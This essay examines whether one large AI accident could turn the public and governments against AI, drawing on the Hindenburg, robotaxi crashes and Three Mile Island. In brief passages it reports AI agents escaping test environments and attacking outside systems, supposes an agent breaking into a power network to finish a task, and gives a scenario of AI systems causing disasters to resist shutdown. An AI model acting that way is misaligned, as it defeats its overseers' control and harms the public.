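# Large AI accidents: how likely they are, what industrial disasters suggest about them, and how to prepare

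## The claim that one accident could turn the world against AI

An AI accident is serious, unintended harm caused by an AI system that fails or behaves in a way its makers did not expect. Most of the accidents on record are small. Cuthbertson (2025), in *It's going to take a catastrophic event for AI safety*, recounts that a robot crushed a worker to death at a Volkswagen factory in Germany, and that faulty facial recognition has led to wrongful arrests. Since late 2025, several of the best-known AI researchers have warned of a single, much larger accident, severe and public enough to change how people and governments treat AI. They usually compare it to a twentieth-century industrial disaster, most often the Hindenburg, a German airship that burned while landing in New Jersey in 1937; Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979; or Chernobyl,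 the Soviet plant where a reactor exploded in 1986.

People who make this claim have in mind a sudden, large accident that can be traced to AI and that nearly everyone sees or hears about within days. These features matter because the prediction is about politics as much as engineering. Road traffic, for example, kills a great many people every year, but no one expects next year's deaths to make people give up cars.

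### What counts as such an event

Misuse, in which a person means to do harm, is not an accident. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates the two by intention, and counts harm as an accident when the developers meant well, followed reasonable safety practices and did not foresee the consequences. Its example from outside AI is the Mariner 1 spacecraft, which was lost because of a single missing hyphen. The paper treats misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, as a third category. The definition of an AI accident given above is wider and includes many cases of misalignment, since no person wanted the harm.

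The wider definition is more useful now that so much AI takes the form of agents. An AI agent uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little human direction. Suppose an agent breaks into a power company's network because that looked like the quickest way to finish its task, though neither its developer nor its user wanted this. If the agent keeps acting against their intentions and they cannot promptly stop it, the situation is a loss of control.

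Slow or scattered harm also differs from a single accident, however large the total. Landymore reports in *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster* that OpenAI has acknowledged that more than half a million people a week have conversations with ChatGPT that show signs of psychosis. That could well add up to more suffering than a plane crash, but the public hears about it through separate stories about individuals, and it doesn't happen on a single day.

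At the other extreme, the claim doesn't cover human extinction, because a disaster can change minds only if people survive it. Most people who use the Chernobyl comparison say so. Stuart Russell, for example, contrasts a Chernobyl-scale event with the "much bigger disaster" he expects if no regulation follows.

### Who predicts what

Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, made the Hindenburg comparison in an interview with *The Guardian* in February 2026. He said the Hindenburg fire destroyed interest in airships everywhere, and "it was a dead technology from that point on". He suggested that a deadly software update for self-driving cars, or an AI decision that brings down a major company, might do the same to AI. RNZ's *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026), which introduces a radio interview of 10 March, adds the example of an AI-driven breach of airline systems and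 reports his prediction that one of these failures will happen. He seems to have given no date or probability. He expects a failure because companies are rushing a promising technology to market before anyone has tested it as thoroughly as one would like. The Royal Society's *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture* (2026), which announces a public lecture he gave around the same time, describes current AI systems as unable to tell what is true or sense the limits of their own knowledge.

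When Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, talks about Chernobyl, he is mostly passing on someone else's opinion. In an interview with Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, he described a conversation with the head of an AI company, whom he would not name. This person saw AI development as an arms race that no company can leave and only government could stop, and expected no effective regulation without a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. In this person's view, such a disaster was "the best we can hope for". Russell told the story again in New Delhi in February 2026. NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* quotes him as saying that the executive's "best case" was a Chernobyl, because it would get governments to regulate.

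The claim is hearsay from one anonymous executive, relayed by Russell, who campaigns for regulation, so it deserves little weight. It does fit what he reports of other executives. In *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*, Bove (2026) reports Russell as saying that every head of a leading AI company wants to "disarm", but that any who did so alone would lose ground to competitors, and investors would then remove them.

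Russell gave Whitworth four specific scenarios: a co-ordinated trading attack on financial markets that sets off a global recession, cyberattacks that bring down communications worldwide, a war or civil conflict started by manipulating people's opinions, and a small engineered pandemic. Each could kill thousands or millions of people, directly or through economic collapse, and cost anywhere from several hundred billion dollars to trillions. Humans might start them using AI as a tool, or AI systems might start them as a retaliatory warning against attempts to shut them down. None of the four is a plain malfunction of the kind Wooldridge describes, in which a bad update makes cars crash.

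Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work behind today's neural networks, is the only one of them to say when he expects it. "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl," he told *The Guardian* in an interview published on 3 November 2026. According to Landymore (2026), *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*, he used Chernobyl as an analogy for an attack on an energy-generating system that causes a massive brownout and takes down power grids or the world financial system for an extended period. EconoTimes' *Hinton Warns AI Could Brown Out Power Grids and Disrupt Finance* (2026) describes two separate events, a grid failure and a week without a working financial system. In either case, he expects people to recover. He compared the year's earlier incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments and attacked outside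 systems, such as the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026, to Three Mile Island, a smaller accident.

Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, made no forecast, although he is often listed with these three. He told *Wired* in June 2026 that almost everyone in the field could agree that "AI doesn't need a Chernobyl moment". This was around the time of a conference in Beijing where American and Chinese researchers were calling for cooperation. Landymore (2026), in *Top AI Researchers Terrified of a "Chernobyl Moment"*, notes that Casper did not elaborate, and takes him to be worried partly about AI's reputation. That is a guess, and Casper may have meant only that a catastrophe would be bad in itself.

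So people who use nearly the same words want different things. Wooldridge fears that the world will lose a useful technology. Some company heads share that fear, according to Tangermann, in *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*, who was summarising a report in *The Economist* from March 2026: they worry about a catastrophe that makes AI publicly toxic. Russell's executive looks at the same prospect and sees the only road to regulation. Hinton is closer to the executive than to Wooldridge. The event "may be enough to make people really pay attention", he said, and by people he meant world leaders other than Donald Trump. Later that month he told Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, that he saw a significant chance of AI exterminating humanity and that far too little effort was going into preventing it. For someone who believes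 that, a recoverable disaster that frightened governments into acting would have something to be said for it. (Russell himself does not recommend waiting for one. He asked governments in New Delhi to look at the risks now and set an acceptable level for each.)

### Accident or attack

Hinton's scenarios could involve either accidents or misuse. He speaks of an attack on the grid, and by Landymore's account the attacker could be AI systems acting on their own or under the direction of malicious people. The same brownout could have three different causes. A utility's own AI agent could misjudge the load and trip the wrong equipment, or an agent that was supposed to stay inside a test environment could get out and sabotage the grid in pursuit of some goal of its own. Both of these would be AI accidents. It would be misuse if a criminal gang told an agent to cause the brownout. Investigators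 might need months to establish which of the three had happened.

The difference affects which precautions would help. Better testing and containment would have helped against the escaped agent, while tighter access to powerful models and stronger defences at the utility would help against the gang. The difference also affects whom people blame. Mario Herger, a technology researcher in Silicon Valley, wrote in 2021 of an "AI Pearl Harbor", meaning an attack in which AI kills thousands of people or steals hundreds of billions of euros. Cuthbertson reports that Herger still expects nobody to take AI safety seriously until something like that happens. But after Pearl Harbor, Americans went to war and built many more aircraft rather than turning against them. A public that blamed a hostile state or a gang for a long power cut might reasonably demand more AI for defence, which would be the opposite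 of what Wooldridge fears and what Russell's executive hopes for.

### Four questions

The claim that one accident could turn the world against AI is really several claims in a row, and it helps to take them apart:

1. Will such an event happen?
2. Will people recognise AI as its cause?
3. Will attitudes change?
4. Will the response reduce the risk?

A yes to one question does not guarantee a yes to the next. If each had a 70% chance of a yes, given a yes to all those before it, the chance of four yeses would be about 24%. The 70% is made up, but the combined chance does shrink with each uncertain step. Wooldridge's version requires only the first three, with a change of attitude so strong that people abandon the technology. The unnamed executive's version requires all four.

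Many risk analysts would class a disaster of this size as a low-probability, high-impact event, unlikely in any one year but so damaging that planners have to take it into account anyway. Hinton evidently thinks the probability is not low at all. Analysts usually compare such a risk with ordinary ones by expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose an AI disaster costing $500 billion, near the bottom of Russell's range, has a 1% chance of happening in a given year. The expected loss is $5 billion a year, the same as from a hundred accidents that are certain to happen that year and cost $50 million each.

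Expected loss treats the hundred small accidents and the rare disaster as equally bad, though a society can absorb the small ones as they come and may not cope with the disaster. Any error in the probability also changes the expected loss by the same factor. If the chance is 0.1% instead of 1%, the expected loss falls from 5 billion to 500 million.

Russell's own reasoning about acceptable risk loosely follows this form. He told Whitworth that if the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million per year, then for human extinction it must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. His figures are, if anything, lenient, because keeping the expected deaths equal would require a much lower chance of extinction. If a meltdown killed 8,000 people, extinction would kill about a million times as many, so its probability would have to be a million times smaller, or one in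 ten trillion.

Some evidence about likelihood comes from near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but caused little or none. The first entry in the AI Incident Database, a public index of harms and close calls, covers the night of 26 September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system wrongly identified sunlight on clouds as five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the computer and did not report an attack.

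A warning shot is an accident or near miss that is small enough to recover from and shows that a larger one is possible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses the term more broadly. Its examples include a small-scale disaster and an AI system that tries a misaligned action and fails, but also an AI system slowly acquiring resources, or the appearance of highly capable systems. The Petrov incident roughly fits the narrower definition, but it warned almost nobody because hardly anyone outside the Soviet military heard about it for years.

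People may not be able to tell whether AI caused an accident. Its role would be fairly clear if a bad software update sent cars off the road. It would be much less clear in Russell's example of a war started by manipulated opinions, since wars have many causes and the manipulators would have every reason to hide. Tangermann writes that early in the 2026 war on Iran, the American military blew up an elementary school and killed more than 160 people, dozens of them children. The Pentagon was reportedly using Anthropic's model Claude to select targets at the time, but the military has refused to say whether AI had any part in planning that strike. Although the strike was widely reported, the public still cannot tell whether it was an AI accident.

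The sharpest objection to Wooldridge is a blog post written in reply to him, flyingpenguin's *The Hindenburg of AI Crashes Every Day, and Nobody Cares*, which argues that AI disasters are already happening. Its examples are patients who die at home after an insurer's algorithm denies their claims, driver-assistance software that kills people on public roads, and chatbots that push users towards suicide. On this view, the Hindenburg stood out from other airship losses because people died in front of cameras and the public could not ignore it. AI's victims, the post argues, are scattered, and companies litigate each case separately and settle it quietly, so no single event will ever stand out, and powerful institutions work to keep it that way.

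The post's argument is broadly persuasive as a description of the present, though it gives examples rather than a count and does not show that anyone deliberately keeps the cases separate. The AI Incident Database recorded 253 incidents in 2024, a record at the time. These included deaths as well as things like a sexist recruiting tool, and Herger attributes the rise to more people using AI. The argument is weaker as a prediction, because scattered harms don't prevent a concentrated one, and no company could quietly settle the claims if an accident shut down banks for a week.

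Political scientists call a sudden, visible disaster that moves a problem up the political agenda a focusing event. Everyone who invokes Chernobyl is predicting one for AI, but policy may change without one. Sean McGregor, who started the AI Incident Database, told Cuthbertson he hopes an index of incidents can do for AI what acid rain, river pollution and oil spills did for the environment, so that nobody has to learn from a Pearl Harbor. Governments dealt with acid rain even though it was never as dramatic to look at as an oil spill. If McGregor's comparison holds, scattered harm can also change policy, given enough patient record-keeping, and flyingpenguin is too pessimistic.

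A focusing event also doesn't guarantee agreement about what it means. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* observes that people interpret the same evidence of AI risk differently, and it asks researchers to find out which warning shots would matter to which decision-makers. Hinton has conceded as much by leaving the American president out of his hopes. Members of that administration have been dismissive of AI safety in general, and Tangermann quotes Vice President JD Vance calling it "hand-wringing". A disaster might change their minds, but they might also see it as the work of a foreign enemy and a reason to develop AI faster.

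Some people also suspect that the warnings are a kind of marketing. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* argues that AI executives talk up future catastrophe to draw attention away from the damage their products do now, whereas the nuclear industry always played its dangers down. Because the charge is about executives who warn of extinction, it fits Russell's anonymous source better than it fits Wooldridge, who sells no AI, calls chatbots "glorified spreadsheets", and by Landymore's account worries most about the flaws in chatbots that people already use. But if the public comes to see all such warnings as marketing, a real warning shot will be less likely to convince people.

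**Whether the response will help.** Tan (2025) doubts that the race to build more powerful systems would slow down even if an accident alarmed everyone and everyone blamed AI. The argument, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes from game theory.

Two rivals are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a human can. The winner gets a prize *V* and the loser gets nothing. If the system goes wrong, which happens with probability *p*, both suffer a catastrophe of size *D*, whoever deployed it. A rival that deploys first can expect (1 − *p*)*V* − *pD*, and one that waits while the other deploys can expect −*pD*. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both cases, so it cancels out, and deploying first is better by (1 − *p*)*V*, which is positive as long as there is any chance of success. Tan calls this the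 cancellation effect.

With a prize of 100, a catastrophe of 1,000 and a 20% chance of disaster, going first is worth −120 and letting the rival go first is worth −200. Both rivals would be better off if neither deployed, but each does better by going first. If the catastrophe is ten times larger, the figures become −1,920 and −2,000, and the gap is still 80. Tan calls conditions like these, in which rational players deploy even though they expect to lose by it, the "suicide region", and in the full model a larger catastrophe widens it. A warning shot might convince both rivals that *p* or *D* is higher than they had thought. That can shrink the advantage of going first, but it cannot make going first worse than waiting.

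This result depends heavily on the assumption that the other side will deploy no matter what. Tan discusses a rival model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose whether to race at all. In that model, mutual restraint can last once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. With the toy numbers above, a player who trusted the other to stop would compare −120 with zero, and would stop as well. A frightening enough accident might or might not create that trust. The winner-takes-all prize is also a strong assumption. If the company that comes second still makes good money, as second-placed AI companies do at present, it loses much less by waiting.

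Even if the argument is correct, Russell's executive could still be right. Tan shows that two measures can close the suicide region: making developers privately liable for the harm, on a sufficient scale, and sharing the winner's prize. A government can impose both on companies under its authority, and an alarmed public might push it to do so. The executive expected a disaster to bring in a regulator who would bind all his competitors at once, rather than to scare them into caution. No regulator has that power over both the United States and China, so Tan's pessimism is much harder to answer in their case.

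## The Hindenburg and the robotaxi crashes: can one accident end a technology?

The airship industry was close to failing before the Hindenburg fire, which Wooldridge's comparison assumes destroyed it. The British, French and American governments had given up on large rigid airships, only two passenger ships were in regular service anywhere, and aeroplanes were about to take over the route. The fire then stopped passenger flights by airship almost at once. Two accidents with self-driving cars, in 2018 and 2023, happened much earlier in their industry's development. Each did lasting damage to one company, but the technology kept growing.

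### The fire at Lakehurst

The Hindenburg was a rigid airship, a fabric-covered metal frame 245 metres long with bags of hydrogen inside to lift it. Hydrogen is light and cheap to make, but it burns fiercely once it mixes with air. On the evening of 6 May 1937, the ship arrived from Frankfurt at the naval air station in Lakehurst, New Jersey, with 97 people on board. Fire broke out near the tail as it came in to land, and in just over half a minute the whole ship lay burning on the ground. Thirteen passengers, 22 crew and one man on the ground died. The other 62 people on board survived. American and German investigators both thought that a static spark had probably lit leaking hydrogen, but they never established why the gas was leaking.

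Several newsreel companies had sent cameramen to film an arrival they expected to be routine. They all missed the start of the fire but filmed much of what followed. Herbert Morrison, a reporter for the Chicago radio station WLS, was describing the landing for a disc recording and kept talking, in obvious distress, as the ship came down. Americans heard him on the radio the next day, though stations then hardly ever broadcast recorded news. The version most people know, with Morrison's voice over the newsreel pictures, was made later.

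Four years earlier, the US Navy's airship Akron crashed in a storm off the coast of the same state, killing 73 people, twice as many as the Hindenburg fire. Few people now know of the Akron, which crashed at night with no camera nearby. So the flyingpenguin post seems to be right that the Hindenburg stood out from other airship losses because people could watch it happen.

### Did the fire kill the airship?

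By 1937 large airships had a terrible record. In October 1930 the British R101 crashed in France on its way to India, killing 48 of the 54 people on board, including the minister responsible for aviation. Britain then scrapped the R100, which had flown to Canada and back that summer, and built no more. France had stopped after losing the Dixmude with everyone on board in 1923. The US Navy lost the Shenandoah in 1925, the Akron in 1933 and the Macon in 1935, and never built another rigid airship. For Wooldridge, the R101 would be a better example than the Hindenburg of a single accident that ended a country's airships.

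The three American ships flew on helium, which does not burn, but bad weather and weak structures destroyed them. Helium would probably have saved the people on the Hindenburg, but it could not have made airships safe in general.

The first political response to the Hindenburg fire was an attempt to make airships safer, and it failed because of Hitler's foreign policy. The Zeppelin company had wanted helium for the Hindenburg, but almost the whole world supply came from American gas fields and American law restricted its export, so the designers used hydrogen. A few months after the fire, Congress loosened the law so that foreign buyers could have helium for commercial airships. The sale still required the consent of Harold Ickes, the interior secretary. After Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, he refused because he feared that Germany would put the gas to military use. The Hindenburg's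 sister ship flew on hydrogen that September and never carried a paying passenger.

The business was also tiny. In 1936, its only full season, the Hindenburg carried about 1,000 passengers on ten round trips between Germany and the United States. The Queen Mary, a British liner that entered service the same year, could carry about twice as many in a single crossing. The only other passenger airship in regular service was the Graf Zeppelin, so the fire destroyed half the world's fleet. The company that ran both ships depended on money from the German government.

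Meanwhile aeroplanes were improving quickly. Pan American began carrying passengers across the Pacific in October 1936, seven months before the fire. In the summer of 1939 it began carrying them across the North Atlantic in Boeing flying boats. These took little more than a day on the northern route, compared with the Hindenburg's usual two to three days. War broke out that September, and in 1940 Germany scrapped its two remaining passenger airships for their metal.

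The fire does explain why the end was so sudden. The Graf Zeppelin was on its way home from Brazil when the Hindenburg burned, and after it landed it never carried paying passengers again. Without the fire, the two ships would probably have flown for two more years, until the war stopped them. Two more good years might have brought in American investors, who were discussing a joint service with the Germans, and a larger fleet using helium might have been harder to abandon. But after the war that fleet would have had to compete with aeroplanes that crossed the ocean several times faster, and it probably could not have done so for long.

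Hydrogen passenger airships came to an end in 1937, but some interest in airships survived, contrary to what Wooldridge said. During the Second World War the US Navy built well over a hundred blimps, smaller helium airships without a rigid frame, and used them to hunt submarines.

### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if anything went wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board, the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

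The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 350 feet away and travelling at about 45 mph. The software classified her first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and as a bicyclist. It never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent and that it could not brake hard enough, within its permitted limit, to prevent one. A human driver would brake hard anyway, to reduce the force of the impact. Uber had designed the system not to do so, and to rely on the operator instead. The operator had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the crash. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

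The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also noted that Herzberg was crossing away from a crosswalk and had drugs in her blood that can impair judgment. But most of its criticism was for Uber, which had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking during tests without fully replacing them. Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The company could check afterwards whether operators had been paying attention, but rarely did. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that Uber "did not make safety the top priority" (Insurance Journal, 2019). Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving such tests.

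The software made a bad mistake, but engineers expect mistakes from a system still in development, so they put safeguards around it. Any one of the safeguards Uber had removed might have saved Herzberg's life.

Uber suspended its tests in Arizona, Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto. Two months later, KQED reported, it pulled its self-driving cars out of Arizona altogether, and about 300 people lost their jobs. It later resumed testing on a smaller scale. Uber sold its self-driving unit to a competitor, Aurora, at the end of 2020, but other companies continued working on self-driving cars.

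### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, then mostly owned by General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. A human driver had hit her first, thrown her into the robotaxi's path and fled. Cruise has called the robotaxi's collision with her unavoidable. But the software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car pulled over, as it would after a minor crash, and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries. According to Fortune (2024), even an exhaustive internal investigation could not establish exactly what Cruise's remote assistance staff had seen that evening.

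Cruise's first explanations to the public and to regulators left out the dragging, according to OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). The company had a 45-second video that showed it. Electrek (2024) reports that Cruise said it tried to send regulators the full video but "internet connectivity issues" cut it short. The California Public Utilities Commission, one of the two state agencies that license robotaxis, complained that it had received no video of the collision, according to InsideEVs.

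Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that investigated for Cruise, concluded that the company's staff had not set out to deceive anyone. It found poor leadership, mistakes of judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). But in November 2024 Cruise admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

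California's Department of Motor Vehicles, the other licensing agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permit about three weeks after the crash, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped its driverless service everywhere. Fortune (2024) reported in January that the company had removed much of its leadership and laid off about a quarter of its staff, and that the Justice Department had opened an inquiry.

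In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding robotaxis, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business, not the crash. But Cruise's driverless service had been off the road for more than a year by then, and that must have contributed a lot to its competitors' large lead.

Without the cover-up, Cruise might have survived the crash. An honest report on the first day might have brought only a short suspension and a software recall. But regulators had doubts about the cars as well as the company, and General Motors might have stopped funding Cruise because of its losses anyway.

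### Public fear before and after

AAA, the American motoring association, regularly asks people whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. The results from before the Tempe crash are in Korosec's *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (2018). The next two sets of results are in AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018) and *Three in Four Americans Remain Afraid of Fully Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019). Later results are in Carlist's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise* and F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025).

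| Survey | Share afraid | Accident since the survey before |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | |
| December 2017 | 63% | |
| April 2018 | 73% | Uber, Tempe |
| January 2019 | 71% | |
| 2022 | 55% | |
| 2023 | 68% | |
| 2024 | 66% | Cruise, San Francisco |
| January 2025 | 61% | |

The 2019 survey had a margin of error of four points. If the others were about as precise, a difference of nearly six points or more between two surveys is unlikely to be chance. The ten-point rise in fear after the Tempe crash is well above that. It reversed two-thirds of the previous year's improvement, and fear had hardly fallen ten months after the crash. Tempe may not explain the whole rise, since a Tesla driver died in California the same month with the car's driver-assistance system on, and AAA itself wrote of "incidents" in the plural.

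There was no such rise after the Cruise crash, although it was all over the news and the company had misled regulators about it. The biggest rise in the table, 13 points between 2022 and 2023, came before that crash and followed no single accident as famous as either of the two. Carlist connects it with the many official investigations into fatal crashes involving driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot. That would be a case of scattered harm changing opinion without a focusing event. (About a quarter of people in the 2023 survey said they were unsure, and the earlier surveys may not have given them that choice, so the fall between 2019 and 2022 may be partly a matter of wording.)

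### Waymo after Cruise

When Cruise lost its permit, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was running the same kind of service on the same streets, and California let it keep its permits. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that Waymo gave 10,000 rides a week in May 2023, five months before the Cruise crash, and 250,000 a week in April 2025. It gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). By February 2026 it was giving more than 400,000 a week, and by October it was operating in 15 American cities.

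Growth has been less steady since. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, finds that Waymo gave 1.53 million rides in California in September 2026, about 50% more than a year earlier. But rides for the whole quarter fell 3% from the previous quarter, perhaps because Waymo had kept its cars off freeways for more than two months. Its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger.

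It is also unclear whether the business can pay for itself. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, and Hong says Waymo relies increasingly on outside investors and lenders. Like the Zeppelin company, Waymo needs backers who will tolerate losses. General Motors gave up on Cruise while plenty of people were still willing to ride in robotaxis, and a bad enough accident could frighten away Waymo's backers too.

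Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is about three such crashes instead of about 58. There were also 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The estimated reduction in serious crashes has grown with mileage, from 85% at about 56 million miles, in the peer-reviewed study that eWeek describes, to 92% at 170 million.

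Waymo makes the comparison itself, and some safety advocates call the data incomplete, as Hawkins (2026) notes in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*. Waymo acknowledges several difficulties with its method. When it cannot get a police report in time, it marks the severity of a crash as unknown. The human figures cover only crashes that police recorded, and the serious-injury figures are not corrected for crashes they missed, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are. These problems seem very unlikely to explain a gap of 58 to three. Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison, since at the national average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have killed only about three people over the whole distance.

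Waymo has also had accidents and faults. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, and that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation. In November 2025 the agency had begun to examine whether a software fix had stopped Waymo's cars from driving past school buses that were stopped with red lights flashing. The cars had done this 19 times in Austin alone, once while a student was crossing. Waymo said it had updated every affected car by mid-November, but most of the violations came after that. So far none of this has hurt Waymo as badly as one crash hurt Cruise.

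Public trust has grown much more slowly than the number of rides. Puma, in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*, reports that 13% of drivers in AAA's January 2025 survey said they would trust a self-driving car, up from 9% a year earlier. Broderick (2026), in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, writes that the public may be warming to the cars but is often still unwilling to hand over the driving. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* finds that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened during 2026, while the share who would consider using it rose. In Los Angeles County, one of Waymo's largest markets, only 5% of 1,280 residents surveyed in spring 2026 had recently used a driverless taxi, and most doubted that the taxis were safe, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026).

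Robotaxis have therefore grown fast in a country where most people are afraid of them. A company needs a permit, funding and enough willing riders, and it can have all three even if most people never ride. Waymo plans to open in London, which will soon test whether this holds abroad. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* finds the British the most wary of the eight nations, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars.

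### When the damage stops at one firm

An accident does more harm to a technology when customers have an alternative. In 1937 people who no longer trusted airships could take an ocean liner, and two years later they could take an aeroplane. But robotaxis have survived their accidents even though people who distrust them can call a taxi with a driver, so the alternative must also look better once people have thought about the accident. The aeroplane was faster than the airship and soon cheaper to run. A human driver is no faster than a Waymo and, on Waymo's figures, injures far more people. Nuclear power is more vulnerable to an accident because its customers can get exactly the same electricity from coal or gas.

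A technology is also more likely to survive an accident if many people already depend on it. Americans put up with about 40,000 road deaths a year because most of them could not get to work without a car, whereas hardly anyone depended on the Hindenburg. But hardly anyone depended on robotaxis in 2023 either, and California could have banned them all with little inconvenience to the public. Reliance therefore explains the survival of ordinary cars much better than that of robotaxis.

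Robotaxis probably survived because Waymo could show it was different from Cruise. It had its own cars, software and permits, so the state could punish one company without affecting the other. Federal rules have also required every operator of driverless cars to report its crashes since 2021, and outsiders can check Waymo's claims against those reports. When the Hindenburg burned, no company other than Zeppelin was flying passengers in airships, so no rival could say that its airships were safer.

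General-purpose AI resembles the car more than the airship in the first two respects. For much of what it does, the only substitute is a person who works more slowly and costs more, and many businesses now depend on it. After a large accident, though, other AI companies would find it much harder than Waymo did to prove that they were safer. Waymo could make its case by counting common events, since average human drivers would have had 58 serious crashes over the miles its cars drove. Disasters are too rare to count in that way. An AI company with a 5% chance of causing a disaster in any given year would still have a 77% chance of getting through five years without one, so the public would learn very little from five clean years. Leading AI companies also train their models by broadly similar methods, and people would reasonably ask whether a flaw in one company's models was present in the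 others. An AI accident on the scale Hinton describes would probably affect more of its industry than the Cruise crash did, though the public might still reject only one use of AI, such as agents that control power grids, and keep the rest.

Both robotaxi crashes were also small, with one person killed in Tempe and one seriously injured in San Francisco. We can't infer much from them about what would happen if, as in Wooldridge's example, a deadly software update struck many self-driving cars on the same day. The school-bus fault, which nearly 3,000 cars shared, is a mild example of how that could happen. Cruise's exit may have made the industry less able to survive such an accident. When California took Cruise off the road in 2023, the state still had a robotaxi service. If a bad update made Waymo's cars crash across 15 cities, there might be no rival of similar size left to show that driverless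 cars could be safe.

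## Three Mile Island, 1979: a near-disaster in a system its operators could not follow

The accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody, and researchers have found no detectable health effects from the radiation. It still frightened much of the United States and led to an overhaul of the rules for nuclear plants. Hinton compared the escaped AI agents of 2026 to this accident. It also prompted Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, to develop a theory of why complicated technologies fail, and other researchers have since applied that theory to AI.

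### How a stuck valve melted half a reactor core

The plant's second reactor, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, had been in commercial service for three months when the accident happened. It had two loops of water. High pressure kept the water in the first loop liquid as it carried heat from the core to steam generators. There the heat boiled the water in the second loop, and the steam drove a turbine. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, describes what went wrong in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. Many of the details come from the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which Jimmy Carter set up under the mathematician John Kemeny.

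At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that sent water to the steam generators stopped. The turbine shut down automatically, followed by the reactor. But a reactor core keeps giving off heat after shutdown, and the steam generators were no longer removing enough of it. Backup pumps started, but no water got through because someone had left the valves on both backup lines closed, according to the NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979). The operators noticed the closed valves after eight minutes.

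Meanwhile the pressure in the first loop rose, and a relief valve opened to let out steam. It should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room indicated that the valve had closed, because the light responded to the electrical signal to close rather than to the valve's actual position.

The operators had no gauge showing how much water was in the core, because the designers had assumed that the vessel around it would always be full. They relied on the water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the first loop that normally holds a cushion of steam. The open valve was at the top of this tank, so the level there rose even as the core lost water. Emergency pumps had come on automatically and were adding 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators had been trained not to let the pressurizer fill completely,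 which could damage the plant, so they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. Later they also turned off the main circulating pumps, which had begun to vibrate. According to the Commission, the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the emergency pumps alone.

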